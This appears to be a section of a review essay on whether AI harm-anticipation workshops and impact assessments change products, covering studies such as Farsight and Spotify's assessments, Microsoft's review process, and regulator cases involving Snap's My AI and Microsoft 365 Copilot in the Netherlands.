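The extra harms might have been trivial, so seven people with experience in responsible AI, including four of the researchers, rated each harm's likelihood and severity. They did not know which tool the participant had used. None of the tools significantly changed the average ratings, but the raters agreed so little that the ratings could easily hide a rise or fall in quality. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when raters agree no more often than chance would predict and 1 when they agree perfectly, was 0.14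 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity. For example, when one participant suggested that a faulty summary could damage a journalist's reputation, three raters scored the likelihood of this harm as 1, 4 and 3 on a four-point scale.

The disagreement also matters for ordinary workshops, which ask the team to rank harms. If experienced people can't agree on which harms are severe, the ranking will depend heavily on who attends.

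The tools also changed how participants approached the task. At first, most started from technical failures, such as an inaccurate summary. Afterwards, more of them started from who might use the product and in what situations. One participant described moving from protecting the company to thinking about users. The written guide had some of this effect too, even though the people who used it did not list more harms, so counting harms misses part of what people learn.

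The researchers tested participants only once after the intervention, immediately afterward, so nobody knows whether the gain lasted a week. The participants were also volunteers examining features they would never have to ship.

### Does a longer list lead to a different product?

The best argument for a longer list is that it is more likely to include a harm the team can and will act on. Suppose each harm has a 5% chance of leading to a design change, independently of the others. A list of five harms then has a 23% chance of producing at least one change, and a list of eight has a 34% chance. That would be a good result for a 25-minute exercise.

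But the calculation assumes that the three extra harms are as useful as the first five. People may well write down the obvious problems first, which would make later ones more likely to be remote or repetitive. If each extra harm has only a 1% chance of leading to a change, the longer list raises the total chance from 23% to 25%. We can't tell from the Farsight experiment which figure is closer to the truth. Participants disagreed about some of the software's suggestions. For example, some thought it relevant that scammers might use a mathematics tutor to explain investment schemes to their victims, while others thought this unrealistic.

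A team also needs to know what to do about a harm, but Farsight did not suggest mitigations, and several users complained. One said that learning about possible misuse without being able to stop it was "adding anxiety". Another worried that people have a limited "empathy quota", which the tool might use up at the expense of more effective work. Wang and colleagues compare the problem to alarm fatigue in hospitals, where staff begin to ignore alarms because most require no action. If the comparison holds, a longer list of harms could make a team less likely to respond.

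However, many participants thought of mitigations without being asked. They proposed letting people appeal when the toxicity detector removed their posts, having a human review its decisions, and collecting more varied examples. One said they would reconsider whether the feature was worth building. These ideas are sensible, but the participants gave up nothing by proposing them, because the product was imaginary. After the experiment, the researchers added links to safety resources, which users receive when they export their list.

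Someone must also explain the harms to whoever makes the decision. Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues (2025), in *Impact Assessment Card*, tested this step with 235 people, including AI developers and compliance specialists. Participants read either a full report on a proposed AI system or a short card about it, then wrote an email supporting or opposing the system. Those with the card finished faster and wrote better emails. Nobody had to act on the emails, so the study doesn't show whether the card would change what developers build.

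### Reaching people who think the exercise is irrelevant

Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model*, sought out people who did not already care about responsible AI (RAI), because enthusiastic volunteers can make a tool look more effective than it is. In 2023, they observed about 22 hours of meetings and working sessions at a technology firm that was trying to introduce RAI practices throughout the organisation.

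The firm had done much of what experts recommend. A governance team had written templates and training materials and personally coached the data scientists, who largely ignored this guidance. One skipped the fairness and validation sections of a system design template and filled in only what she needed for her immediate task. Another, asked about possible concerns, replied at once that the project had none. In the project meetings the governance team attended, responsible AI came up only once, in passing.

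One team completed its assessment templates after making its decisions, solely to show clients that it had complied. This is a clear case of decoupling, because the templates could not have influenced those decisions. Clients who received them would have had no way of knowing when they were completed. The researchers studied only one firm and observed meetings rather than daily work, so they may have missed informal conversations about harm. Still, the observations are valuable because they do not rely on what people say about themselves in interviews.

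Nahar and colleagues concluded that the firm needed motivated staff more than better templates, so they built software that writes short, vivid stories about harm a developer's own system could cause. In one story, a program that schedules lift repairs keeps postponing maintenance on the accessible lift because hardly anyone uses it. The lift breaks down and traps a disabled employee for hours.

They tested the stories on 29 practitioners, recruited through advertisements about evaluating machine learning in general to avoid attracting only enthusiasts. Participants examined their own projects, which makes the experiment more realistic than most. Everyone first looked for one type of unfairness without any stories, then for another type with either vivid stories or plain ones of similar length.

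| Average per participant | Plain stories | Vivid stories |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes on first task (no stories) | 7.5 | 5.4 |
| Minutes on second task (with stories) | 8.3 | 16.6 |
| Harms listed in first task | 1.46 | 1.31 |
| Harms listed in second task | 1.31 | 2.31 |
| New categories of harm in second task | 0.31 | 1.38 |

The vivid stories held people's attention. But participants may have spent some of the extra time reading, because they could request up to three more stories, and one spent 31 minutes working through five. Nahar and colleagues put little weight on the number of harms, since people often repeat themselves, and more on the number of new categories. The five participants who already championed responsible AI did about equally well with either kind of story, which fits the idea that vivid stories mainly help people who would otherwise rush through the exercise.

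The software favours severe and surprising harms, which are not necessarily the likely ones. In a separate check, about 89% of the vivid stories counted as relevant to the system, compared with 98% of the plain ones. A team with time for only one fix might choose the problem in the most memorable story over a less striking problem that affects more people.

Two months later, the researchers emailed 25 of the participants to ask whether they had done anything as a result. Nine replied, including six who had read vivid stories, and all six described changes. One had recruited a more diverse group of people for data collection, one had tightened the standards for labelling data, and another had added safety checks on training data and several layers of filters. The person who added the checks and filters had said at the start of the session that societal harms were very low in their field, code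 generation. Of the three who had read plain stories, one had changed nothing, one vaguely intended to use AI more responsibly, and one had plans but had not yet acted on them.

These replies are encouraging because they describe design changes to real systems. But nobody checked them, and 16 people did not reply. Those who had changed nothing had less reason to do so. The question also invited people to credit the session with improvements they might have made anyway. One of the reported changes was an update to a product's terms and conditions, which is more a change to a document than to the design.

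### Who feels free to criticise

A team can only discuss the harms that its members are willing to mention. Widder and colleagues studied this with 16 people from three corporate teams and one activist group, all of whom had discussed AI ethics with their colleagues. Each group played the game *What Could Go Wrong?* for 90 minutes. The researchers then interviewed all but one of the players individually about how the game differed from discussions at work.

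People in the corporate teams often held back concerns because they considered them out of scope. One employee recalled that when someone raised the effect of large language models on the climate, colleagues replied that they had been told to use the models. Engineers sometimes dismissed a problem as a rare case that would never happen. The company's ethics forms could also narrow the discussion, for example by asking whether a system used protected demographic information but not how it might affect society.

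Some employees also worried about their reputations. One woman, whom others had called too negative, was trying to disagree only about the issues she felt most strongly about. She had no engineering background, and when an engineer with 20 years at the company said something that seemed wrong to her, she wondered whether she was the one who was mistaken. Several people said they spoke more freely during the game because their manager was absent and nothing they said would affect their pay. But a manager's presence doesn't always stop people from speaking freely. One team played with its manager and reported no difficulty speaking up, and its members worked on ethics full-time and regarded one another as peers.

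The game's hypothetical nature helped broaden the conversation, but also disconnected it from product decisions. Widder and colleagues conclude that such games are unlikely to change products directly, although they may help employees find allies for later collective action. This seems plausible, but it is based on only one session per team and the interviews that followed. The researchers did not track any products or find out whether the new allies later acted together.

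If Widder and colleagues are right about scope, companies will have trouble interpreting their own workshop results. A short list of harms might mean the product is fairly safe, or that the people who saw the worst problems kept quiet. Asking for written suggestions before the meeting might help participants who fear a manager, but it would do little if participants share a belief that certain subjects are irrelevant.

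### What happens after the workshop

*Brokering Ethics* (Worth, Panagiotidou and Simperl, 2025) examines how organisations use the Data Ethics Canvas, a single page of questions about a project's data, the people it affects and ways to reduce harm. The Open Data Institute, a British non-profit, published the canvas in 2017 and counted 3,525 downloads in 2024. People in an organisation usually fill it in together at a workshop. Some organisations combine it with other exercises, such as consequence scanning, in which a team considers what its product might lead to.

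The researchers interviewed 22 people who had used the canvas since 2021, many of whom had helped other organisations use it. Two said it had stopped projects by showing they were too risky. Five said it had allowed projects to go ahead, because people realised they could address their concerns. Others had used the results to brief senior managers or add entries to a project's risk register.

More people mentioned approvals than cancellations, which is not necessarily a bad sign, since a good workshop should sometimes find a mitigation that makes a useful project acceptable. But the approval is only justified if someone carries out the mitigation, and the people who ran the workshops often did not know whether anyone had. None of the organisations had formally evaluated what the canvas changed. A workshop might therefore reassure a nervous team and let the project proceed without changing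 the product.

Participants described several barriers to acting on the results. Some found a workshop of one to three hours too short to work out the necessary actions. Others said the canvas helped them see what to think about but not how to fix it, which is similar to the complaints about Farsight. Worth and colleagues add that someone with decision-making authority needs to take part. One interviewee had used a workshop to show senior colleagues why data ethics mattered. The organisation went on to require ethics activities across the team, with strict rules about acting on the concerns they raised. The workshop's main effect there was on the organisation's procedures, which may matter more in the long run than any single product.

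These accounts are probably more favourable than the average user's. Most of the interviewees championed the canvas in their organisations, seven worked for its publisher, and two of the three researchers worked there part-time, though not on the canvas. The two cancelled projects are among the most interesting results in the study, but readers cannot tell what they were or who else had objected to them, because the researchers protected confidentiality by not asking for details of particular projects.

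### Social scientists in the laboratory

Workshops usually last a few hours, but Erik Fisher, a researcher at Arizona State University, joined a nanotechnology laboratory for 33 months and regularly discussed the researchers' decisions with them. *Nanotechnology and Society* reports that the study aimed only to make researchers aware that they could change their decisions, without pushing them to do so, but one researcher did change several.

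Fisher then organised a larger programme in which ten doctoral students would each spend time in two laboratories, usually for about 12 weeks. The students repeatedly asked researchers about their current decisions, including what considerations mattered and what alternatives they had. *Sociotechnical Integration Research* describes three stages. At first, social and ethical factors influence the work without anyone noticing. The researchers then begin to recognise these factors, and finally take them into account when making decisions.

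Fisher and Guston (2012), in *STIR*, their annual report on the programme, say that researchers often started by denying that they made decisions at all. Over time, they tended to mention more considerations and alternatives, but this only "occasionally" led them to change a decision. This resembles the lengthening lists in the Farsight experiment, except that in this programme an observer stayed to see what people did next.

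The report describes several changes. In one laboratory, a student's questions about safety started a debate, after which several people began wearing lab coats again. In another, a researcher called a discussion about the disposal of nanomaterials a waste of time, but soon afterwards he stopped putting them in the municipal waste. He also held a meeting to decide whether they were hazardous, but the group could not agree. A genetics laboratory started a newsletter for patients.

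There was also one recorded change of research direction. A scientist was studying whether nanoparticles in dishwasher detergent stick to plates. After finding none during the wet cycle, he examined the dry cycle, which gave much more revealing results. Paul Ellwood, the doctoral student in that laboratory, noted that they had discussed the switch earlier. The discussions may well have helped, but finding nothing in the wet cycle was also an obvious reason to try the dry one.

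The waste disposal case is more convincing, because the researcher had dismissed the subject beforehand and the new practice did not make his work easier. But Fisher and Guston were reporting on their own programme and chose which cases to describe. They also had no comparison group of laboratories that worked without a visiting social scientist.

It is also unclear whether the method would work as well in an AI company. The scientist with the detergent could change his own experiments, but an engineer usually needs the product team to agree to a mitigation. A company would also have to let an outsider watch its decisions for weeks. Many of the teams Widder and colleagues approached were reluctant to give them access even to study discussions, because the work was sensitive.

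A year and a half after one of the studies, the laboratory's director said that only some of the changes had "stuck". The director thought a change lasted only if it was connected to the graduate student's own research goals.

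## Impact assessments run inside companies

An impact assessment covers much of the same ground as a harm anticipation workshop, but it leaves a written record, and someone outside the team often has to read it. If that reader can demand changes, the assessment can affect the product in a way that most workshops can't. Regulators, public bodies and customers require some assessments, and companies run others voluntarily. Microsoft has published its assessment form, its rules and counts of its reviews. A group that includes Spotify staff has studied 107 assessments at a company that is evidently Spotify.

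### One assessment at Microsoft

Microsoft requires an impact assessment for every AI system it builds. According to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Standard, v2* (2022), the company's rules for AI products, a team should complete the assessment early, typically while it is still deciding what the product is for. The team fills in Microsoft's *Responsible AI Impact Assessment Template* (2022), a 17-page form. If a team wanted to build software that ranks job applicants, the process under these rules would look roughly like this:

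| Step | What happens |
|---|---|
| Description | The team writes down what the software does, where it will operate and each use it intends |
| People and harms | For each use, the team lists the people affected, such as applicants and recruiters, and how each could benefit or suffer |
| Failure and misuse | The team describes predictable errors, such as rejecting a good applicant, and ways to misuse the software |
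| Sensitive uses | The team notes that the software could affect someone's access to employment, and reports it to Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI |
| Mitigations | The team gathers all the harms in one table and adds its initial ideas for reducing them |
| Sign-off | Reviewers approve the assessment before development starts |

A use is sensitive if it seriously affects a person's legal position or life opportunities (such as access to employment), risks significant physical or psychological injury, or threatens human rights. Microsoft explains in its submission to the *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* that some uses are also restricted, meaning the Office of Responsible AI has already set limits on them, typically on development or deployment.

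At a minimum, sign-off requires the product manager to verify that the assessment is complete and each reviewer to confirm that people with different expertise contributed to it. Neither has to judge whether the remaining harms are acceptable. Each part of the company can require further approvals, and a strict reviewer could presumably refuse approval. But a team could meet the form's minimum requirements with several harms unresolved, as long as it had discussed them.

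The standard has firmer rules for later stages. If the evidence doesn't support an intended use, the team must close the gap, discontinue the system, or stop presenting it as suitable for that use and tell current customers. Other rules are more flexible. If a system misses its release criteria for human oversight, the team consults the reviewers and writes a plan for managing the gap "until it can be closed". If the software serves one demographic group worse than another, the team must reconsider the design, but it can then record justifiable reasons for any remaining difference and publish that difference for customers. In these cases, the team can write a document instead of changing the design. An employer who reads it might buy other software, but job applicants can't choose which software the employer uses.

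The process also depends on how the team describes its product. A team that fails to see how its software affects employment may never reach the expert reviewers. The data scientist who immediately told Nahar and colleagues that a project raised no concerns would probably have left the sensitive-use boxes empty.

### The review of sensitive uses

The review by the Office of Responsible AI is the step most likely to change a product, because the product team must follow any requirements it sets. Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) describes a reviewing team that includes engineers, lawyers and social scientists and can call on a panel of experts from across the company. The reviewers' requirements often go beyond the general standard.

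Microsoft's reviewers had handled more than 1,900 submissions since 2019, according to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026). Over 450 of these came between July 2025 and June 2026, about nine a week and roughly double the average rate of the earlier years. More than 30% of the recent cases involved agents or similar autonomous features. Nearly 30% were systems built for particular customers, and about a fifth of those were for healthcare and life sciences. Microsoft also reports nearly 2,500 reviews of generative AI over the same 12 months.

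These figures show that product teams submit a lot of work for review. They are very little evidence of what the review achieves, because the chapter on release decisions gives no number for products that reviewers rejected, delayed or changed. Submissions may have risen because teams have become more careful, or just because Microsoft is building more AI. The 2,500 are also described differently in different places, as cases that teams submitted, as releases that Microsoft assessed, and as features or products that it reviewed. A proposal that a team submitted and then abandoned would count as a submitted case but not as an assessed release.

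In 2023, Biometric Update's *Microsoft outlines approach to regulating risks of its biometric tech* reported that Microsoft said it had declined to build and deploy specific AI applications. If Microsoft can sort its cases by industry, it could presumably also count the ones it turned down. Publishing that number would at least let outsiders tell whether refusals are rare.

Microsoft has since rewritten its standard and changed how products enter the process. Employees now answer a few factual questions, and software directs them to the requirements that match the apparent risk. This should help people who know little about responsible AI, and factual questions leave less room for judgement than the 2022 form did. But a wrong answer at the start is now more harmful, because the answers determine which requirements the team sees. Microsoft says it has added quality controls to deal with this,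 but does not report how many errors they catch.

### What 107 assessments found

*Algorithmic Impact Assessments at Scale* (Ashar, Ginena and colleagues, 2024) is the most detailed study of internal assessments. The five researchers analysed 107 assessments from a large audio-streaming platform and interviewed eight of its employees, including engineers, product leaders and people who ran the assessments. Two of the researchers worked at Spotify, and a third had led its work on algorithmic responsibility.

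In 2021, the platform introduced central requirements for teams that build algorithms. The teams then filled in a form with more than two dozen questions about systems that recommend music and podcasts, personalise the service or manage subscriptions. The researchers analysed the answers to nine of these questions, which covered:

- whether the team had measured unequal outcomes for listeners or creators
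- whether it had changed anything to address possible harms
- how large a difference in outcomes would call for a correction
- what the realistic worst case was
- where the system's performance might vary
- what the sources of risk were, such as unrepresentative training data
- what later effects the team expected
- what made the system hard to test
- what the team would want from an outside adviser or auditor

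Each team had a trained representative who helped with the answers, reviewed them and made a plan to address any problems. This solves a common difficulty with forms, because the team can ask someone what a question means and what to do next. But the representative might have been reluctant to find fault with answers they had helped to write.

The answers were often specific. One system created compilations of an artist's work, but only for artists with a minimum number of tracks. Another used listeners' ages to choose nostalgic songs, which could leave out whole genres. Recommendations could be less relevant in newer markets because the company had less data about listeners there. Fraud detection could wrongly block paying customers. An engineer can address a minimum number of tracks more easily than "bias" in general.

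Ashar and colleagues credit the assessments with several results. The assessments led to formal workstreams that improved recommendations and search, and made data for tracking the platform's effects easier to obtain. Some teams went beyond the requirements of privacy law and limited their data use to what the product needed. Others added safety mechanisms to keep the system from unintentionally promoting certain content. The assessments also informed the company's work on dangerous and deceptive material.

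The better recommendations, reduced data use and safety mechanisms are design changes, so they are stronger evidence than a longer list of harms would be. But the paper doesn't report how many of the 107 systems changed. The remedies teams described in the forms included work they had only planned, and the researchers reported no later check on whether it happened. The study also had no comparison group of similar systems without assessments, and product teams had helped decide which systems were important enough to assess. Some of the improvements to search and recommendations might have happened anyway, since the company makes money from both.

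The company funded the study, and outsiders can't repeat it because the completed forms contain trade secrets. Still, the researchers were fairly open about what went wrong, writing that assessments did not always produce momentum, solutions or visible results, and describing obstacles in some detail.

Some obstacles were technical. Teams had inherited old systems after reorganisations and did not fully understand them. They often lacked a measure of harm, or had one but did not know what level was concerning. One system had to assemble its content within a tenth of a second, which limited the analysis it could run. A team might also find that the problem lay in a system that supplied its data but belonged to another team, and have little influence over that team's priorities.

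Other teams knew what to do but had no time or engineers to do it. Other commitments often came before the work they had identified in an assessment, until the company made responsibility an official priority. Employees who took part only because it was "the right thing to do" were not always motivated, especially when the form seemed like extra paperwork. They responded better to specific guidance and recognition from their managers, so Ashar and colleagues recommend including the work in performance reviews.

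### Can a better form help?

Several research groups have tested or redesigned the assessment form. Their trials measured people's opinions of a template, or what they considered after using it. None of the groups followed a product to see whether anyone acted on the answers.

*Assessing AI Impact Assessments* (Johnson and Heidari, 2023) describes a March 2023 trial of three impact assessment templates with 38 students in a university course on AI ethics. The templates came from Microsoft, the Canadian government and the US government. The students worked in small teams during an 80-minute online class and played a machine learning scientist, a product manager and a user representative. Half the teams assessed a realistic video chatbot that customers could use for any purpose, and half assessed a version that interviewed job applicants.

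Half of the students changed their minds about which value was most urgent for their product. On a five-point scale, average concern about generative AI rose from 4.00 to 4.32, and the responsibility students assigned to machine learning experts rose from 4.24 to 4.50. Johnson and Heidari ran no significance tests because the sample was small. Of the 19 students whose level of concern changed, 15 became more concerned (p = 0.02 by a sign test). But the sign test assumes independent answers, and teammates had discussed the task together. All the students also filled in some template, and an hour of discussion without one might have raised their concern just as much.

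The students' concerns varied with the template they used. Five students who used Microsoft's form, which has a section on stereotyping, named stereotyping as a top concern afterwards, and nobody else did. Several students who used the US form, the only one with a question about effects on children, became concerned about children. As with a checklist, people who use a template may miss harms that its designers left out.

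One student found Microsoft's form "good at identifying harms" but not much help with mitigations. Others struggled because they had too little information about the product, and one thought the form suited finished products better than ideas. This is a problem for any company that wants assessments done early, when a team may not yet know which data or model it will use.

In *Co-designing an AI Impact Assessment Report Template*, Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues (2024) tested the finished report instead of the process of writing it. They developed a template with 14 practitioners and six compliance experts, then used it to describe a real application that supports people in meetings. Eight practitioners from the same company and five compliance experts compared this report with a more basic one. They rated the new report more complete and broader in scope, but found both easy to use.

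This evidence concerns the quality of a document. Two people who had worked on the application supplied the information, and the researchers put it into the template, so the trial did not test whether a busy team would fill it in well. The published age, expertise and experience of the eight practitioners are identical to those of eight people who had helped design the template. If this is not a mistake in the paper, the practitioners were rating their own work. Six participants wanted software to fill in the report, which would save time but might remove the need to think about the answers.

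The people who invent a technology may be even further from the decision to release it. Deng, Barocas and Wortman Vaughan interviewed 25 researchers from 12 technology companies for *Supporting Industry Computing Researchers* (2024), and designed a template with them and 16 specialists. Fifteen research interns at one large company then had a week to apply it to their current projects.

The trial used real projects, which is an advantage over the classroom study, but it relied on the interns' own opinions of whether the template was useful and had helped them identify impacts. To protect unpublished research, Deng and colleagues did not analyse what the interns had written. They had hoped to recruit full-time researchers, who were reluctant to spend a week on the template or to reveal their projects. Employees could easily show the same reluctance if a company introduced a template for everyday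 use.

The 25 interviews contain more evidence about action, most of it discouraging. Many researchers thought that product teams should deal with the harms, since those teams decided how to use the research. Some did not know whether a product team would adopt their work. One said that after handing over the results, "you basically lose control". Product teams were often in a hurry. A researcher who worked on automatic image descriptions published a paper about the models' limitations, but by then the product team had already built the models into new features. Another researcher described a team that ignored the research group's guidelines and added facial recognition to tools for the company's own workers.

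Some harms were never recorded on a form because nobody mentioned them. A junior researcher worried that people, especially those under 18, would misuse a face-swapping program, but kept quiet because "I don't want to be a buzz killer" when the manager was excited. A better template might have helped this researcher describe the problem, though they had already noticed it. The questions did seem to help two other researchers, who had dismissed the need for assessments in their fields but then identified possible accidental misuses while working on the template.

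### Products that an assessment may have changed

In October 2019, Google launched a service that identifies celebrities in video. It had commissioned BSR, a non-profit consultancy, to assess the service's effects on human rights. *Google's Human Rights by Design* (Allison-Hope, Darnton and Lee, 2019) explains that the service was for media and entertainment companies and used a database of celebrity images that Google had licensed. The service was therefore much narrower than one that could identify anyone in a crowd.

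BSR worked with Google's product team throughout the assessment. Its *Google Celebrity Recognition API Human Rights Assessment* (2019) reports that Google built BSR's recommendations into "key elements" of the service's development. Google's *Respecting rights* adds that the process encouraged product managers to think about problems in a new way. An assessor who is present while engineers are still making decisions is much more likely to influence them than one who reads a form afterwards.

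It is harder to say what BSR's advice changed. Google hired BSR to assess a celebrity recognition service, so the most important limit, recognising only celebrities, was probably part of the plan from the start. BSR may well have added or tightened other safeguards, but an outsider would need to see Google's plan from before the assessment to credit it with a particular one. These accounts also come from Google, which paid for the work, and BSR, which did it.

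Microsoft describes a case with a clearer link between review and product. Smart Impression drafts the summary of a radiology report. The reviewers of sensitive uses identified the risk that a draft would not match the radiologist's findings, and they issued requirements. To meet them, the product team kept the feature off unless a radiologist chose to use it, and prevented any draft from entering a patient's record without the radiologist's approval. The team also added a way to send feedback and documented the feature's limits.

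The first two measures are design changes that address the risk directly, and Microsoft attributes them to the reviewers' requirements. But the company chose which cases to publish, and it does not describe the design before the review. The team might have required a doctor's approval anyway, because hospitals would probably have objected to a tool that could write in patients' records without it. Keeping the feature off by default is perhaps better evidence of the review's influence, because it is likely to reduce use of the product.

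Commercial and ethical reasons are also difficult to separate in Copilot Health, a service that answers medical questions. During its review, Microsoft identified two main risks. Answers might rely on poor sources, and users might leave out important details, such as a recent long flight when they ask about calf pain. The team gave priority to credible medical sources and designed the service to ask follow-up questions. In May 2026, it released the service only to selected adults in the United States, the group it had studied in its user research. These mitigations are sensible, but Microsoft also had a commercial reason to avoid poor sources, because relying on them would have made the product worse.

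Customers can also prompt changes that internal reviews did not. Microsoft's product teams assessed the risks of Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant for office software, before launch and again for every new release. Yet customers' administrators could not switch off its web searches without affecting other features. Customers complained, and in November 2024 Microsoft added a separate setting for web searches. The company describes the original design, the complaints and the resulting change, so the change can clearly be attributed to customers.

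## Impact assessments demanded by regulators, public bodies and customers

In the assessments described so far, the company usually wrote the questions, chose the reviewers and decided what to do about the answers. A regulator, a government or a large customer can take over some of these roles. These outsiders can compare the assessment with the product, and if they can also ban the product or refuse to buy it, the company has a strong reason to respond. The company may still only improve the document, because that is often all the outsider asks for.

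Two European cases left enough dated records to show whether the product changed or only the document improved. Both involve a data protection impact assessment, which British and EU law requires before an organisation uses personal data in a way that is likely to put people's rights at high risk. The organisation must describe what it will do with the data, consider whether this is necessary and proportionate, assess the risks and list measures to reduce them. If a high risk would remain despite those measures, it must consult the regulator before going ahead.

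### Snap's My AI chatbot

Snap, which makes the messaging app Snapchat, began considering a chatbot in January 2023 and launched one the next month. The chatbot, My AI, runs on OpenAI's technology. Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), later investigated whether Snap had assessed the risks properly. The ICO's *Decision of the Information Commissioner* (2024) gives the dates of all five versions of Snap's assessment.

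| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 February 2023 | Snap completes its first assessment |
| 27 February 2023 | Snap launches My AI for paying subscribers |
| 13 April 2023 | Second assessment |
| 19 April 2023 | Snap gives My AI to all British users |
| 19 May 2023 | Third assessment; on the same day, the ICO formally demands every version |
| 26 May 2023 | Fourth assessment |
| 6 October 2023 | The ICO publishes provisional findings and threatens to stop My AI from using British users' data |
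| 22 November 2023 | Fifth assessment |
| 18–22 December 2023 | Snap changes the notice that users see when they first open My AI |
| By 13 February 2024 | Parents can switch My AI off on a teenager's account |
| 21 May 2024 | The ICO closes the case |

In the first four versions, Snap set out the risks in a table of one-word ratings without giving reasons. For users aged 13 to 17, it rated harm as "probable" and "significant". It rated the risk remaining after its mitigations as "high" and marked it "accepted". By its own ratings, Snap had knowingly launched a product that posed a high risk to children, and it had not consulted the regulator.

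Snap told the ICO that the rating was a mistake. According to a senior executive's signed statement, staff had decided at meetings just before the launch that the remaining risk was medium. Someone recorded this wrongly, and nobody noticed the error in the next three versions. The ICO accepted the explanation but remarked on the contrast with Snap's description of its process as "rigorous".

If the explanation is true, the form can hardly have influenced the launch, because anyone who relied on it would have seen that it contradicted the decision. Snap may still have considered the risks. It said that its detailed analysis was in other internal documents, and the meetings may have been thorough. But the legally required assessment had apparently become a separate piece of paperwork, which is a good example of decoupling.

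Outsiders would probably never have learned this without the ICO's legal powers. When the regulator first asked for the assessment informally, Snap declined, calling it a "live document" that it was still updating. A researcher would have had to accept that refusal, but the ICO could make a formal demand. Snap then sent the three earliest versions with parts blacked out, and the ICO had to insist on complete copies.

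### What Snap changed

The ICO's threat of enforcement clearly improved Snap's risk assessment. In October 2023, the ICO's *UK Information Commissioner issues preliminary enforcement notice against Snap* (2023) described "a worrying failure" to assess the risks to children and other users before launch. Less than seven weeks later, Snap produced its fifth assessment. It traced users' data step by step through Snap, OpenAI and Microsoft, which supplied the chatbot's advertisements. It also described seven risks, gave reasons for each rating and explained why Snap had rejected other mitigations. A separate section assessed the effects on teenagers under each of the 15 principles in the ICO's code for children's services.

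Fewer changes reached the product, and the best-documented one was to the notice that users see when they first open My AI. In the first three assessments, Snap relied on this notice to tell people not to share confidential or sensitive information. In May 2023, it moved the instruction to a support page, although there was evidence that users were sharing sensitive information. The ICO objected to the move in its provisional findings, and about ten weeks later Snap revised the notice so that it again discouraged users from sharing such information.

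This is strong evidence that the ICO changed the product, because Snap corrected that specific omission after the regulator criticised it. But the correction mostly restored a warning that users had seen at launch, so in this respect the product was little safer than it had been nine months earlier. Warnings are also weak protection, since people often dismiss them unread. The decision contains no evidence on whether teenagers shared less after the notice changed.

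The parental switch is a bigger design change because it can remove the chatbot from a child's account. The ICO had complained that the first two assessments listed no extra protection for teenagers, even though Snap recognised they faced greater risks. Snap introduced the switch within about four months of that complaint. But the ICO had not asked for a switch, so Snap may already have been planning one or may have added it to satisfy parents.

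Other measures appeared for the first time in the fifth assessment but were already in place. For instance, Snap explained that it sends OpenAI a user's age group so that My AI can give teenagers suitable answers. It had told the ICO in July 2023, before the threat, that it was already doing this. Counting the new mitigations in the fifth assessment would therefore overstate how much the product had changed.

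The ICO did have the power to refuse, but the threatened order would have lasted only until Snap produced an assessment that met the legal requirements. Snap did not have to show that its judgements were right. For example, it had concluded that people would if anything be "more tentative" about sharing private information with My AI than with older online services, which seems doubtful for a product that Snap described internally as an "AI best friend". The ICO took no position on this conclusion and was satisfied that Snap had considered the question. It also made no finding on whether My AI complied with data protection law more generally.

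The regulator also acted late. More than a third of My AI's daily users were aged 13 to 17 while it was available only to subscribers, and Snap did not have an assessment that satisfied the ICO until almost nine months after launch. When it closed the case, the ICO (2024) warned other companies to deal with the data protection risks of generative AI before releasing products. The warning may have had more effect than the changes to My AI if other companies listened, but nobody has measured this.

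### Microsoft 365 Copilot in the Netherlands

A large customer can cause a developer serious trouble by advising others not to buy its product, even though it can't order the product off the market. In December 2024, two Dutch organisations, SLM Rijk and SURF, published an assessment of the office assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot. SLM Rijk is the Ministry of Justice team that manages the central government's dealings with Microsoft, Google and Amazon, and SURF is the IT cooperative of Dutch universities and other educational and research institutions. Working together spared each institution from investigating the product alone and gave all of them more influence over Microsoft.

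SLM Rijk's *M365 Copilot DPIA en FRAIA* (2024), a memo to government departments, reports that the assessors identified four high risks, mainly because Microsoft was not open about how it handled personal data. People could not fully exercise their right to see what data Microsoft held about them. Organisations could not ensure that Copilot handled personal data accurately, and had too little control over the data that Microsoft said it needed to run the service. SLM had repeatedly contacted Microsoft and suggested solutions, but by 18 December Microsoft had made no concrete commitments. SLM therefore advised that government bodies could not yet use Copilot lawfully, although small, controlled pilots could continue.

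The refusal was only partial, and it narrowed as the advice spread. IBD's *Notitie DPIA MS Copilot* (2025), written for municipalities, repeated the recommendation not to use Copilot but limited it to work that involves personal data. According to the note, a municipality that wants help writing about a local event takes little or no risk. That advice is reasonable, but it left Microsoft part of the market that it could serve without changing anything.

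Microsoft then sent SLM a list of commitments with a deadline of 4 April 2025. According to de Ranitz's *Microsoft Update*, a post on Microsoft's Dutch site, the company met them early. Privacy Company, a consultancy working for SURF, reassessed the product that September. Its *Update DPIA on Microsoft 365 Copilot for education* (2025) lists two medium risks and nine low ones.

| Concern | Microsoft's commitment | Rating in September 2025 |
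|---|---|---|
| How long Microsoft keeps diagnostic data, the technical records of people's use | Keep personal data in these records for at most 18 months, with exceptions for security and legal needs | Medium, because the assessors considered 18 months excessive |
| People's requests to see their own data | Look for a better format with SLM and provide a reading guide | Low |
| Unclear descriptions of the data that Microsoft collects | Provide more detailed categories, purposes and retention times | Low |
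| False statements about people in Copilot's answers | Discuss an industry standard and investigate ways for customers to check accuracy | Medium, because Microsoft had not finished its planned improvements |

Only the first commitment was a definite promise to handle data differently, while the others were to explain, discuss or investigate. Microsoft also wrote in its letter that it understood SLM would amend the assessment to reflect that the concerns "have been addressed". The two sides were therefore negotiating partly over the assessment itself, which mattered commercially because Dutch institutions used it to decide whether to buy.

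Some of the new documents were still proper remedies. If people cannot find out what a company knows about them, a clear explanation solves at least part of the problem. For example, the assessors had found empty fields in the files that people received when they asked for their data. Microsoft explained that it did not collect data for those fields, according to PPC Land's *SURF downgrades Microsoft Copilot education risks to medium while privacy concerns persist*. Such an explanation can justify a lower rating, but it doesn't reduce how much data Microsoft collects. During the reassessment, Privacy Company intercepted network traffic and found 208 types of records about people's use of Copilot.

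Accuracy was harder to fix. In one test, the assessors asked Copilot about international data transfers. It suggested five recent scientific papers with different titles, all of which cited the same article from the assessors' own files. Microsoft promised interface changes that would add "friction" to encourage users to check answers. In September 2025, the details were confidential and Microsoft had not released the changes, so SURF could not count on them.

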